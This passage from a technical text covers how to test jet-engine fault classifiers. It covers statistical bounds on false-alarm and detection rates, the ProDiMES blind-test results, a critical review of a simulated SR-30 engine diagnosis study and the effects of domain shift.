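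If the program crashes halfway through the test, the engineers can rerun it on the same engines as long as nobody has seen a score. Once they have seen a score and changed the model, they need different engines for the next test.

### What a clean result can establish

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms in *n* independent healthy flights. If its true false-alarm rate is *F*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every value of *F* that would make this probability less than 5 percent. The largest value left is

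*F* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Showing that the rate is below one per 1,000 flights therefore takes about 3,000 flights without a false alarm. If some false alarms occur, the test has to be longer:

| False alarms in the test | Healthy flights needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
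| 10 | 17,000 |

The shortest test is also the hardest for a good classifier to pass. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of one in 2,000 flights, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 flights without a false alarm. It has a 76 percent chance of passing the test that allows up to ten false alarms in 17,000 flights. Engineers have to choose the number of flights and the number of false alarms allowed before they start. If they extend the test each time a false alarm would cause a failure, they give a poor classifier several chances to pass.

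The same reasoning gives a lower limit for the detection rate. If the classifier detects all of *n* independent faults, its true detection rate is above 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95 percent confidence:

| Faults tested, all detected | Detection rate is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A classifier that detects all 20 faults in a test could therefore still miss one fault in seven. With one miss in 20, the lower limit on its detection rate drops to 78 percent. The first row matches the size of the real-engine test that Rinehart and Simon analysed, which had two bleed-valve faults.

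These limits apply to one fault type at a time. Testing a classifier for 18 fault types on 20 engines with each fault would take 360 faulty engines. Even if the classifier detected every fault, the chance that at least one of the 18 limits is wrong could be well above 5 percent. To be 95 percent confident about all 18 at once, engineers would have to lower each limit from 86 to about 75 percent.

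### Why engines and fault events are the units

Both formulas assume independent cases, but flights by the same engine are not independent. Suppose a small share of healthy engines are unusual enough to trigger the classifier on every flight. If the 3,000 clean flights came from only ten engines, the test could rule out only shares above 26 percent. With 300 engines flying ten flights each, the limit would be 1 percent.

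Errors are usually less strongly linked than that. Survey statisticians use a correction for such clustered data that also gives a rough answer here:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of flights per engine, *ρ* is the correlation between errors on two flights by the same engine, and *n*ₑ is the equivalent number of independent flights. With a correlation of only 0.05, 3,000 flights from ten engines are worth about 190 independent flights, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 1.6 percent. The same number of flights from 300 engines is worth about 2,070, which gives a limit of 0.14 percent. A test without false alarms provides no estimate of *ρ*, so engineers have to get it from development data on many engines.

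Counting each reading as an independent test greatly overstates the evidence. If none of the 144,000 readings from a two-hour flight triggers an alarm, the 3/*n* rule appears to show a false-alarm rate below one in 48,000 readings, but all the data come from one engine on one day. For detection, the unit to count is the fault event. Twenty recordings of one seeded fault show how much the noise varies from run to run, but they count as one fault because the next engine with that fault may respond differently.

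### Tuning on the test set

If engineers adjust a classifier after seeing its test result and rerun the same test, how far they can trust the new result depends on how much they adjusted the classifier. If they only raise one alarm threshold until the last false alarm disappears, the 3/*n* limit still holds for independent flights. If they do this for eight sensors, each with its own threshold, the limit weakens to about 13/*n*, so 3,000 flights without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is below one in 230. If they retrain a neural network on the test flights, no formula of this kind gives a useful limit, because the network can memorise them.

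Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable to model selection on the test data, since anyone can score a model on that data as often as they like. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, trained networks on the C-MAPSS engines to predict remaining life and, on two of the four subsets, the type of failure. They held out some training engines to decide which version of each network to keep. But among networks with different settings, they reported the one with the lowest remaining-life error on the test engines, "following C-MAPSS practice". They said that no separate data existed for that comparison and acknowledged that their results may be optimistic.

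They could have created the missing data by dividing the held-out training engines into two groups, one for each decision, though each group would have been small. They point out that they applied the same rule to all the methods they compared. This makes the comparison fairer, but a method with more settings to try gets more chances at a lucky score. Their method has a setting that the standard network lacks, and they trained separate models for different values of it. On the FD002 subset, the two methods' errors were 0.218 and 0.223, a gap small enough for selection to explain. Selection is harder to credit for the gap on FD001, where the errors were 0.224 and 0.283. They also selected on the error at the last recorded flight and reported the error averaged over all flights, which probably reduces the bias from selection.

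### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers commonly use one per billion flight hours as the target rate for failures that could destroy an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) showed that testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low. By the 3/*n* rule, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

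Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix errors, but this also requires far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but confirming their independence at such low failure rates would require an equally impractical amount of testing.

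Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an observer with almost no prior opinion should believe about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

so a program that has survived 10,000 hours has an even chance of surviving the next 10,000, and a chance of about one in 100,000 of surviving a billion. An observer can be more confident only by starting with strong beliefs from elsewhere, such as the quality of the development process or experience with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini argued that such evidence cannot justify confidence at the level of one in a billion.

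A fault classifier can meet the target more easily than flight-control software, because it can miss a fault only when an engine has one. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 engine hours and nothing except the classifier would catch it. The classifier could then miss one such fault in 10,000 and still meet the target. But demonstrating this would require testing it on 30,000 independent faults without a miss. A fleet of 1,000 engines that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have 30 such faults a year, so collecting them would take 1,000 years. A simulator could produce 30,000 faults quickly, but the result would apply only to simulated faults. This is a strong reason to keep other protections, such as fixed temperature limits and inspections, alongside the classifier. A classifier that only suggests inspections has a far easier target, so a test of a few thousand flights may be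 enough.

### What developers can still see in a blind test

In most blind tests, the developers receive the sensor readings without the labels, so they can still study the readings before they send back their answers. In the 2025 data challenge of the Prognostics and Health Management Society, entrants predicted how many flights remained before three maintenance jobs on simulated engines. The organisers supplied labelled data for four engines and unlabelled data for two further sets of four. *Maintenance Service Events Prediction Modeling of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines*, by Pankaj, Joshi and colleagues, describes the entry from the software company MathWorks, which came first in the public test phase.

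The challenge had some realistic difficulties. The unlabelled engines lacked two of the sensors in the training data, and four of them flew over a wider range of speeds and altitudes than the training engines and wore out faster. The team estimated the missing readings from the other sensors. The organisers also split each engine's history into files and shuffled them. The team put the files back in order by matching the engine's condition at the end of one file to its condition at the start of another. They also adjusted some of the final predictions by hand because every training engine stopped at exactly 20,000 flights.

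If organisers give entrants the blind test files and ask only for answers, teams can use later flights to interpret earlier ones and can edit their classifier's output. An installed classifier works without either, so the winning score may be much better than the trained models would achieve unaided. Organisers can prevent this by asking for the program instead and running it themselves, one flight at a time.

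### How the ProDiMES blind test works

NASA released ProDiMES (Propulsion Diagnostic Method Evaluation Strategy) in August 2009 so that groups could compare their methods on the same problem. The software includes a simulator, based on C-MAPSS, that generates as many labelled training engines as a developer wants. It also comes with blind test data, according to Simon (2010), *Propulsion Diagnostic Method Evaluation Strategy (ProDiMES) User's Guide*, but NASA keeps the labels. Participants send NASA a diagnosis for every flight, either "no fault" or one of 18 faults, and receive their scores and the other participants' anonymous scores.

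The blind set contains 9,991 simulated engines with 50 flights each. Each flight has one snapshot at takeoff and one at cruise, with readings from 11 sensors. Engines wear at different rates, and no engine has more than one fault. Abrupt faults appear at full size from one flight to the next, while "rapid" faults grow over several flights. Participants may raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 flights, so a method cannot improve its detection rate simply by raising more alarms.

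Simon and colleagues divide each engine's history into four parts for scoring:

| Part of the history | Flights | Use in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Initial window | The first 10, always healthy | None; a method can use them to learn the engine's normal readings |
| Pre-fault window | Healthy flights after the tenth | False-alarm rate |
| Fault window | The first 10 flights with an abrupt fault, or 15 with a rapid one | Detection rate and correct labels |
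| Post-fault window | All later flights | None |

This leaves more than 268,000 healthy flights and 62,000 faulty ones. These numbers are consistent with about 5,000 engines, half the fleet, developing a fault. With 5,000 independent faults, the standard error of a detection rate is at most about 0.7 percentage points.

### The first four results

Sixteen people or groups downloaded the software, and developers presented four methods at a workshop in February 2012. Two came from NASA, one from the University of Liège and one from Wright State University.

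| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Latency in flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted least squares (NASA) | 0.092% | 44.7% | 43.4% | 1.4% | 4.9 |
| Neural network for labelling (NASA) | 0.092% | 44.7% | 43.7% | 1.0% | 4.9 |
| Kalman filter (Liège) | 0.092% | 50.9% | 46.7% | 4.2% | 4.0 |
| Bank of estimators (Wright State) | 0.094% | 51.9% | 45.2% | 6.8% | 4.2 |

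All four methods met the limit on false alarms. Their rates were close because the later entrants aimed for the rate of the first. Each raised about 250 false alarms in 268,000 flights. If the alarms were independent, then even with that many flights the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate of the best methods would be 0.102 percent, just above the permitted 0.1 percent.

Only one of the four methods used a neural network, and the network named faults after they had been detected, so these results provide little evidence of how well machine learning detects faults. Both NASA methods detected faults with much the same smoothing and threshold rule that Simon, Bird and colleagues had tried on the benchmark's forerunner. NASA trained the network on 100 simulated examples of each of the 18 faults. The researchers expected it to beat least squares clearly, because it can represent nonlinear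 effects and can learn that a component fault never improves an engine's performance, but its share of correct labels was only 0.3 percentage points higher.

The Liège method uses a Kalman filter to update an estimate of each engine's gradual wear after every flight. It then tests whether a sudden jump in the last five flights would explain the readings much better than wear alone. The Wright State method compares nine signals with thresholds. After an alarm, it runs one estimator for each type of fault and picks the fault whose estimator best fits the readings.

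### Why the detection rates look low

Each flight in the fault window counts as a separate case, so latency alone lowers the detection rate considerably. With NASA's latency of 4.9 flights, a method that flags every flight after the delay scores about 51 percent on an abrupt fault and 68 percent on a rapid one. If the two kinds were equally common, a method with this latency would score about 61 percent overall even if it detected every fault.

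NASA's detection rate of 44.7 percent is lower than that, so its detector must also have missed some faults throughout the window. It caught roughly 73 percent of the faults at some point in the window, and the same calculation gives 75 percent for Liège and 79 percent for Wright State. These figures are closer to what an airline would want to know, but they leave out any faults the methods first flagged after the window closed.

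All four methods diagnosed faults in the high-pressure compressor, both turbines and the stator vanes fairly reliably, but had trouble with the low-pressure compressor, the bleed valve, and the sensors for core speed, fan inlet pressure and ambient pressure. Koskoletos, Aretakis and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Aircraft Engine Diagnostic Methods Through ProDiMES*, found that a low-pressure compressor fault and a bleed-valve fault change the seven main readings in similar ways, as do a fan fault and a fan-speed sensor that reads too high.

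The main problem with the two pressure sensors is that their faults are small compared with the noise. Liège and Wright State both added a special check for these faults. Wright State's check calculates the aircraft's Mach number from the two pressures and compares it with the average for the engine's first ten flights. Both methods were much better than NASA's at diagnosing ambient-pressure faults.

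### Later results on the same blind set

In 2018, Koskoletos and colleagues submitted three methods for testing on the ProDiMES blind set. All three used the same detector, which adds up small deviations over successive flights until the total crosses a limit, and had a detection rate of 48.5 percent. The detector had reached 53.4 percent on 9,480 engines that the team simulated with ProDiMES. The share of correct labels was also higher on those engines, at 47.7 to 49.3 percent compared with 45.0 to 46.1 percent on the blind set. The drop is too large to be chance. The team's fleet may have had an easier mix of faults. Both sets came from the same simulator, so a difference of five points can arise even when the type of data stays the same.

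Pérez-Ruiz, Tang and Loboda (2021), in *Aircraft Engine Gas-Path Monitoring and Diagnostics Framework*, compared twelve entries, including two of their own. The table shows the best of the three 2018 entries from Koskoletos and colleagues and the other later results:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Correctly labelled | Latency in flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules (2016) | 0.098% | 45.7% | not reported | 4.3 |
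| Nearest neighbours (2018) | 0.092% | 48.5% | 46.1% | 4.7 |
| Support vector machine (2018) | 0.096% | 52.5% | 52.2% | 3.3 |
| Improved fuzzy rules (2019) | 0.096% | 52.2% | 49.4% | 4.5 |
| Extreme learning machine (2021) | 0.042% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 3.5 |
| The same with a second classifier (2021) | 0.084% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 3.3 |

An extreme learning machine is a neural network with one hidden layer whose input weights are random and fixed, so training only calculates the output weights. Unlike NASA's network, the extreme learning machine was also trained on data from healthy engines, so it detected and labelled faults in one step. The best entry used a second, slower classifier instead whenever the network's two highest outputs were close.

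Between 2012 and 2021, the best detection rate rose from 51.9 to 55.7 percent, while the best share of correct labels rose more, from 46.7 to 55.4 percent. The 2021 entries rarely gave a fault the wrong fault label, probably because their training data contained many more healthy engines than faulty ones, so the classifiers labelled most doubtful cases healthy. For example, more than 80 percent of the flights with a faulty ambient-pressure sensor were classified as healthy.

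Pérez-Ruiz and colleagues controlled the false-alarm rate by changing the number of healthy engines in the training data. For their tests on the benchmark's 190 open engines, they chose 1,200 healthy training engines by checking the results on those same 190. The 0.035 percent false-alarm rate they report for these tests is therefore partly a result of tuning. For the blind set they used 2,000, but they do not explain how they found the best number without the labels. If they sent NASA several versions to find it, the test was no longer fully blind. With so many engines in the blind set, though, trying a few versions would probably have raised the score by about a point at most.

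### What participants wanted changed

People at the 2012 workshop thought the problem was suitably difficult, but they asked for more realism:

- **Sensor data:** outliers, missing readings, the rounding that occurs when electronics digitise a signal, and more realistic correlations between sensors.
- **Available measurements:** fewer sensors, because many engines do not measure pressure and temperature between the two compressors, and cruise data only.
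- **Flights:** variations in operating conditions taken from real flight records.
- **Faults:** more realistic sizes, faults that come and go, and more than one fault in an engine.
- **Maintenance:** overhauls that restore some of an engine's lost performance.

Several of these would probably lower the scores. Without the two measurements between the compressors, low-pressure compressor faults would be even harder to separate from bleed-valve faults. An overhaul causes a sudden change in a healthy engine, so a detector that looks for sudden changes would tend to raise a false alarm.

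Participants also said that taking part was difficult without funding, and one disliked having their results compared with others'. One suggestion was to turn ProDiMES into a conference challenge to attract more entrants.

In *Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench*, Bolemant and Noethen have since built a simulated data set with some of the requested features. It contains only cruise snapshots and includes random outliers, sensors that drift or jump, and engines with several faults. They publish the correct value of every reading alongside the faulty one, which is useful for training a model to clean up noisy data. But anyone can also find the sensor faults by subtracting one value from the other, so a score on this data is reliable only if developers don't use the answers until the model is finished.

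## The SR-30 laboratory jet engine study

Richa Singh's *On-board Fault Diagnosis of a Laboratory Mini SR-30 Gas Turbine Engine* (2021) describes training four kinds of classifier on simulated data to recognise faults in the fuel supply and sensors of a small teaching engine. Singh picked one and ran it in software that can read the engine's instruments live, a test that Singh calls "on-board". The study is much smaller than the ProDiMES comparisons, but it includes enough detail to trace most of the scores back to the underlying data.

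### The engine and its simulator

The SR-30 is a turbojet, so all its air passes through the core. It has one compressor and one turbine on a single shaft. Callinan and Hikiss (2002), in *Operating Experience with the Turbine Technologies SR-30 Turbojet Engine Test System*, describe one that they ran with students at Loyola Marymount University. The engine produces about 130 newtons of thrust, roughly 1/3,000 that of the airliner engine in C-MAPSS, and idles at about 50,000 revolutions per minute. Sensors measure temperature and pressure at five points along the gas path, and other instruments measure shaft speed, fuel flow and thrust.

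Singh considered it unfeasible to create faults in the real engine and used a simulator instead. It solves three differential equations, for the pressure after the compressor, the pressure after the turbine, and the shaft speed *N*. The equation for speed is

d*N*/d*t* = (60/2π)² (*W*ₜ − *W*꜀) / (*N I*)

where *W*ₜ is the power from the turbine, *W*꜀ the power the compressor uses and *I* the shaft's moment of inertia. The shaft speeds up whenever the turbine supplies more power than the compressor needs. A small neural network, trained on recordings, represents the fuel system. It predicts the fuel flow from the signal sent to the servo that moves the throttle lever.

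To check the simulator, Singh fed it the fuel flow from an experiment and compared the predicted shaft speed with the measured one. The reported accuracy is 88.2 percent for the simulator and 88.9 percent for the fuel network. Singh does not define either percentage or report how well the simulated temperatures and pressures match the engine's.

### Faults, noise and training

For each type of fault, Singh simulated 20 runs of 100 seconds, sampled ten times a second. Each sample contains 12 values: fuel flow, shaft speed, and the temperature and pressure at five points. The air temperature and pressure at the inlet are constant in the simulator, so two of the 12 values carry no information.

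The study covers two actuator faults. In a lock-in-place fault, the throttle lever jams, and in an offset fault, the fuel system delivers 5 to 15 percent too much fuel. To simulate a sensor fault, Singh scaled the healthy reading up or down. The test faults changed the compressor exit temperature by 5 percent and the turbine inlet temperature by 4 to 6 percent. Singh also added Gaussian noise of "±2%" to the readings. The two data sets are called FD001 and FD002, like two of the C-MAPSS subsets, but are unrelated to them.

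Singh then removed outliers, put the channels on a common scale and trained the classifiers in MATLAB with fivefold cross-validation, dividing the data into folds at random. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) calculates a flat boundary between the classes from their averages and shared spread. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the flat boundary with the widest margin. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a sample the label of the most similar training samples, and a decision tree compares one reading at a time with a threshold. Each monitored sensor has its own classifier, so the system can report several faulty sensors at once.

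Each cell of this table gives accuracy, F1 and training time:

| Classifier | Actuator faults | Compressor-exit temperature sensor | Turbine-inlet temperature sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 98.6%, 0.98, 0.56 s | 99.8%, 0.985, 1.47 s | 95.5%, 0.964, 4.02 s |
| Linear SVM | 99%, 0.989, 9.58 s | 99.9%, 0.99, 10.6 s | 95.5%, 0.964, 267.1 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.5%, 0.939, 2.31 s | 98.6%, 0.96, 3.32 s | 92.7%, 0.911, 5.46 s |
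| Decision tree | 97.4%, 0.97, 0.82 s | 81.9%, 0.859, 0.75 s | 74.3%, 0.823, 1.72 s |

The two linear classifiers did best on the sensor faults, and the decision tree did badly. This is plausible because a biased thermocouple shows up as a mismatch between its reading and the others, and a tree that tests one reading at a time needs many splits to approximate that relationship.

Some of the scores for the compressor-exit sensor are inconsistent. Accuracy and F1 together determine roughly what share of the samples was faulty, and that share is about 7 percent for LDA but at least 55 percent for the decision tree. The two classifiers cannot have been scored in the same way on the same data, so the comparison between them is less reliable than it appears in the table.

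### The test called "on-board"

For live use, a data acquisition system sends the engine's readings to LabView, a program for controlling instruments. MATLAB reads them from LabView through OPC, a standard for exchanging data between industrial programs, and passes them to the trained classifiers. The screen shows a lamp for each monitored sensor, which is green while that sensor's classifier labels the samples healthy and turns red when it detects a fault.

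The published results of this stage used simulated faults. Singh states that the "on-board performance is evaluated offline" on a test data set, and that the in-house simulator supplied the data for the test with several sensors. The classifier ran in MATLAB rather than on an engine's control computer, so this was not a hardware-in-the-loop test in the usual sense either.

For actuator faults, the LDA classifier labelled every healthy sample correctly and missed no faults. It took 4 percent of the lock-in-place samples for offset faults and 1 percent of the offset samples for lock-in-place faults. The sensor results were weaker:

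| Test | Healthy samples flagged | Faulty samples called healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor-exit temperature, alone | 0% | 10.7% |
| Compressor-exit temperature, with two other sensors | 0% | 13.9% |
| Turbine-inlet temperature, with two other sensors | 0% | 15.8% |
| Third sensor, with two other sensors | 0% | 11.3% |

The caption for the third sensor's matrix repeats the name of the turbine-inlet sensor, probably by mistake. The classifier tested on the turbine-inlet sensor alone was 93 percent accurate. If it also raised no false alarms and half the samples were faulty, it missed about 14 percent of the faulty ones.

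Accuracy for the compressor-exit sensor fell from 99.8 percent in cross-validation to 94.6 percent in this test. Both figures come from the same simulator, so the drop does not measure the effect of moving from the laboratory to the engine.

Part of the drop may only reflect a different mix of healthy and faulty samples. The classifier correctly labelled 100 percent of the healthy samples and 89.3 percent of the faulty ones. The 94.6 percent accuracy is the average of these two rates, as it would be if the test had equal numbers of each. If only 7 percent of the test samples had been faulty, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of 99.3 percent. But the classifier did get worse at finding faults. Its F1 of 0.985 in cross-validation means it missed at most about 3 percent of the faulty samples there, and it missed 10.7 percent in the later test. The faults in the training data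 may have been larger, but Singh does not give their sizes.

### A jammed lever looks like a steady throttle

The perfect separation of healthy and jammed engines needs an explanation, because the 12 listed inputs include the fuel flow but not the command sent to the servo. An engine with a stuck throttle lever settles at the speed that matches its fuel flow, with the same temperatures and pressures as a healthy engine at that setting. The fault shows only when the commanded fuel flow differs from the actual one, so a classifier has to know the command to detect it.

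Singh may have given the actuator classifier the command as well. If not, the classifier probably learned a detail of the simulated runs, such as the fuel flow at which the lever happened to stick. Repeating the test with the lever jammed at other positions would show which is true.

### How accurate the simulator has to be

A classifier trained in a simulator learns the simulator's healthy readings. If the simulated compressor exit temperature is 5 percent too low at some speed, a healthy real engine at that speed will look to the classifier like an engine whose sensor reads 5 percent too high. The simulator's error therefore has to be well below the size of the faults, which is 4 to 6 percent in this study.

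The 88.2 percent figure does not show whether the simulation is accurate enough. If it means 100 minus the average percentage error, the simulated speed is off by 11.8 percent on average, or about 8,300 revolutions per minute at 70,000. That would be twice the size of the sensor faults. But MATLAB users often report a "fit" that compares the error with how much the signal varies during the run. If the speed varied with a standard deviation of 10,000 revolutions per minute, a fit of 88.2 percent would mean a typical error of about 1,200, or 1.7 percent of 70,000. Under either definition, the figure measures the accuracy of the simulated speed, while the faults are in temperature sensors.

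A newer SR-30 simulator has been checked more thoroughly. Ibrahem (2025), in *Development of a Physics-Based Dynamic Model For a Micro Gas Turbine Engine*, reports a mean square error of 0.116 percent for shaft speed against a real engine. If this is the average of the squared relative errors, a typical error is about 3.4 percent. Ibrahem compared the temperatures and pressures only with those from another program, GasTurb 10, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with an engine. At the design point, the temperatures differed by less than 1 percent, but the pressure after the turbine differed by 4.4 percent. At the lowest speed compared, which was 65 percent of the design speed and close to idle, the airflow differed by 12 percent.

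Real SR-30 sensors have errors that random noise does not reproduce. When Callinan and Hikiss calculated the efficiency of their engine's parts from its readings, they got 111 percent for the turbine and 211 percent for the exhaust nozzle. They attributed these impossible results mainly to the thermocouples. The exhaust probe is about 5 millimetres thick, and cold surfaces fill more than half of its field of view. It loses heat to them and reads significantly lower than the true gas temperature. This error stays the same from one sample to the next, as a sensor fault would. A classifier that has seen only simulated healthy engines could report a fault in this probe from the first minute, even though nothing has changed.

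Some of the simulator's simplifications may also make faults easier to find than on a real engine. Singh lists the combustor's outlet pressure as a constant 96 percent of its inlet pressure. If the simulator applies this ratio at every speed, the readings from the pressure sensors on either side of the combustor always have the same ratio apart from noise, so a bias in one sensor stands out. In a real engine, the pressure loss changes with the airflow.

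### The unexplained noise and fault sizes

The "±2%" could be the standard deviation of the noise or the limit of its range, and the difference matters. Suppose it is the standard deviation, and that the classifier judges one sample at a time. Even if the other sensors revealed the true temperature exactly, a 5 percent bias would be only 2.5 standard deviations. The best possible rule would put the alarm threshold halfway and reach an accuracy of

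Φ(1.25) = 89.4%

with equal numbers of healthy and faulty samples. Singh's classifier reached 94.6 percent. Either the noise was smaller or the classifier combined several samples for each decision. To miss only 10.7 percent of the faulty samples with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5 percent, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.3 percent or less.

It is also unclear whether the fault percentages apply to temperatures in kelvin or Celsius. At Ibrahem's design point, the air leaves the compressor at 467 kelvin, or 194 °C, so a 5 percent fault is 23 degrees if calculated in kelvin but only 10 degrees if calculated in Celsius. Singh's simulator works in kelvin, so 23 degrees is more likely. On that scale, the faults at the turbine inlet, where the design temperature is 985 kelvin, would be 39 to 59 degrees. Readers need to know the scale to compare the faults with a thermocouple's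 accuracy.

Singh also reports that the system catches deviations of more than 3 percent. No published result shows the detection rate at different fault sizes, so readers cannot check this claim.

### Random folds and the choice of LDA

With 20 runs of 1,000 samples, random folds put samples from nearly every run in both the training and test sets, as described under leakage. This probably has little effect on Singh's LDA scores, because a two-class LDA model with 12 inputs has only 12 weights and a constant, which limits its ability to memorise runs, and all the runs come from one simulated engine without differences in wear. Leakage can raise the nearest-neighbour classifier's score the most, because that classifier compares each sample directly with stored ones. Its true accuracy may therefore be further below the linear classifiers' than the table shows.

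The later test does not seem to have this problem. The data summary lists 10 training sets and 3 test sets for actuator faults, and 20 and 5 for sensor faults. Singh does not define a set, but if each is a run, the test runs were new to the classifier. With three actuator classes and five sensor classes, there would also be about one test run per class. The 89.3 percent detection rate would then describe samples from a single fault event, and given the limits of small held-out tests, detecting one event is almost no evidence that the classifier would detect the next.

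Singh chose LDA for the on-board system because the SVM took much longer to train, although the SVM was as accurate or slightly more accurate in every comparison. Singh calls training time critical for real-time diagnosis, but engineers train the classifier before they install it, so longer training does not slow the engine's monitor. The monitor's speed depends on how long the classifier takes to label a sample, which Singh does not report. LDA and the SVM should be equally fast, since both add up 12 weighted readings and compare the total with a threshold. Of the four classifiers, only the nearest-neighbour classifier would be noticeably slower, since it has to search through its stored samples each time.

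LDA is still a sensible choice. It is simple, and an engineer can read its weights to see which sensors it relies on.

### No false alarms, on a short test

The test had as many faulty samples as healthy ones, so accuracy on it is a poor guide to how the system would perform on an engine that is healthy nearly all the time. On such an engine, the system's usefulness depends on how close its true false-alarm rate is to zero.

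Singh gives percentages without counts. If the healthy part of the test was one run of 1,000 samples, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent could have produced no false alarms, even if the samples were independent. Callinan and Hikiss needed about half an hour for a typical test session, which is 18,000 samples at ten samples a second. Over that many samples, the same rate would turn the lamp red about 54 times on a healthy engine.

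The 10.7 percent miss rate may be less serious than it looks if the misses are scattered at random, because a biased thermocouple stays biased and the lamp would turn red within a fraction of a second. But if the misses all occur at one throttle setting, an engine held at that setting could run with a bad sensor and a green lamp.

### Faulty sensors and faulty engines

Singh leaves faults in engine components for future work, but a component fault can look like a sensor fault. With Ibrahem's design values, a compressor that lost about 12 percent of its efficiency at the same pressure ratio would heat the air by an extra 23 degrees, the same amount that the simulated sensor fault adds to the reading. The classifier was trained to recognize only two conditions, a healthy sensor and a faulty one, so it could well turn the lamp red.

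Earlier work on the same type of engine had tried to separate sensor faults from engine faults. Nott, Ölçmen and colleagues (2007), in *SR-30 turbojet engine real-time sensor health monitoring using neural networks*, used a neural network to detect when a sensor became noisier and a statistical method to detect when it became biased. A Bayesian network then assessed whether several failures indicated an engine fault or were unrelated. The researchers reported that the system worked equally well during start-up and normal running.

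### The same link on a running engine

Another group has used the same route from LabView through OPC to MATLAB with a real engine. In *Fault Detection and Isolation of an Aircraft Turbojet Engine*, Nyulászi, Andoga and colleagues (2018) ran a small turbojet, the iSTC-21v, and added sensor faults to its readings in software because they could not physically damage the sensors.

For each of nine measurements, the study's system compares the sensor with two models that calculate the same value from other sensors. If the sensor disagrees with both, the system treats it as faulty and substitutes a model's value. It reports a sensor fault when only one sensor is wrong and an engine fault when three or more are wrong. The system is not a trained classifier. In single 80-second runs, it replaced a speed signal that the team had set to zero and another that they had raised by 10,000 revolutions per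 minute.

These faults were much larger than Singh's. The system calls the speed sensor faulty only when its reading differs by more than 1,252 revolutions per minute from one model and by more than 3,363 from the other. At 45,000 revolutions per minute, the larger limit is 7.5 percent of the speed, so a sensor reading 5 percent too high would often go undetected. The limits are wide because the team set them from the models' largest errors on real data. The models had been fitted to recordings from this same engine, yet the better of the two for compressor-outlet temperature still had an average error of 5.2 percent. That percentage is of a Celsius reading, so it represents fewer degrees than 5.2 percent of a kelvin reading would. Even so, an error of this size makes it doubtful that a simulator checked only on shaft speed could support the detection of 5 percent temperature faults on a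 real SR-30.

### What the study supports, and the tests to add

Singh's results are good evidence that, for this simulator's faults and noise, a simple linear classifier can find a 5 percent temperature bias in most samples and tell a jammed throttle from an excess of fuel. The study also provides a working design for a laboratory demonstration, in which several exported classifiers run side by side on a stream of data and an operator sees their results. Singh published the later, lower scores with the confusion matrices and stated that the faults were simulated, but the study has no data on how often the system would be wrong on a real SR-30.

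Most of the missing evidence is within reach of a university laboratory:

| Gap | Test that would close it |
|---|---|
| Random folds | Keep each 100-second run in one fold, and publish the missed faults for each run |
| Undefined simulator accuracy | Feed recorded fuel flow to the simulator and compare every temperature and pressure with the engine's, from idle to full speed |
| No healthy data from the engine | Run the classifiers during ordinary sessions on several days and count the red lamps |
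| Simulated sensor faults only | Add biases in software to live readings, as Nyulászi and colleagues did |
| Few fault sizes | Repeat the test with biases from 1 to 10 percent and plot the detection rate |
| No component faults | Simulate a worn compressor and record which lamps turn red |
| No timing | Measure the delay from the sensor to the lamp |

The first test needs no new data, and LDA trains in seconds. The next test should count the red lamps on a healthy engine. If the lamps are red most of the time, the simulator has to be corrected before any test with faults is worth running.

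An operator could also reproduce at least one actuator fault on the real engine without damaging it. The laboratory already moves the throttle lever by computer, so the operator could simulate a jammed lever by making the servo hold its position while the recorded command changes. At moderate speed this carries little more risk than a normal run, provided the operator can still cut the fuel. The SR-30's emergency procedure is to switch off the fuel pump.

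## How live sensor data differs from test data

If a lamp turned red on a healthy SR-30, the most likely reason would be that the engine's real readings differ from the simulated ones its classifiers learned from. Domain shift is any difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. Some shifts cause false alarms, which crews soon notice. Others hide faults and can go unnoticed for years because there is no alarm to investigate.

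### Changes in the inputs, in prevalence and in the faults

The probability of meeting a set of readings *x* on an engine in condition *y* is

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*)

where *p*(*y*) is how common the condition is and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes the readings it produces. If faults become rarer, *p*(*y*) changes. If hot weather raises a temperature on every engine, the inputs change but each fault still has the same effect. If a fault moves the readings less in service than it did in the simulator, *p*(*x* | *y*) changes for that fault alone.

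Suppose a classifier uses only the difference between the measured and the expected compressor exit temperature, in standard deviations of the noise. It flags a flight if the difference exceeds 3.09, so its false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent. A fault that adds 4.37 then has a detection rate of 90 percent. These are the rates of the rare-fault example, with 10 faulty flights in 100,000:

| Change after the test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
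|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.1% | 8% |
| All readings rise by 1 | 99% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| All readings fall by 1 | 61% | 0.002% | 74% |
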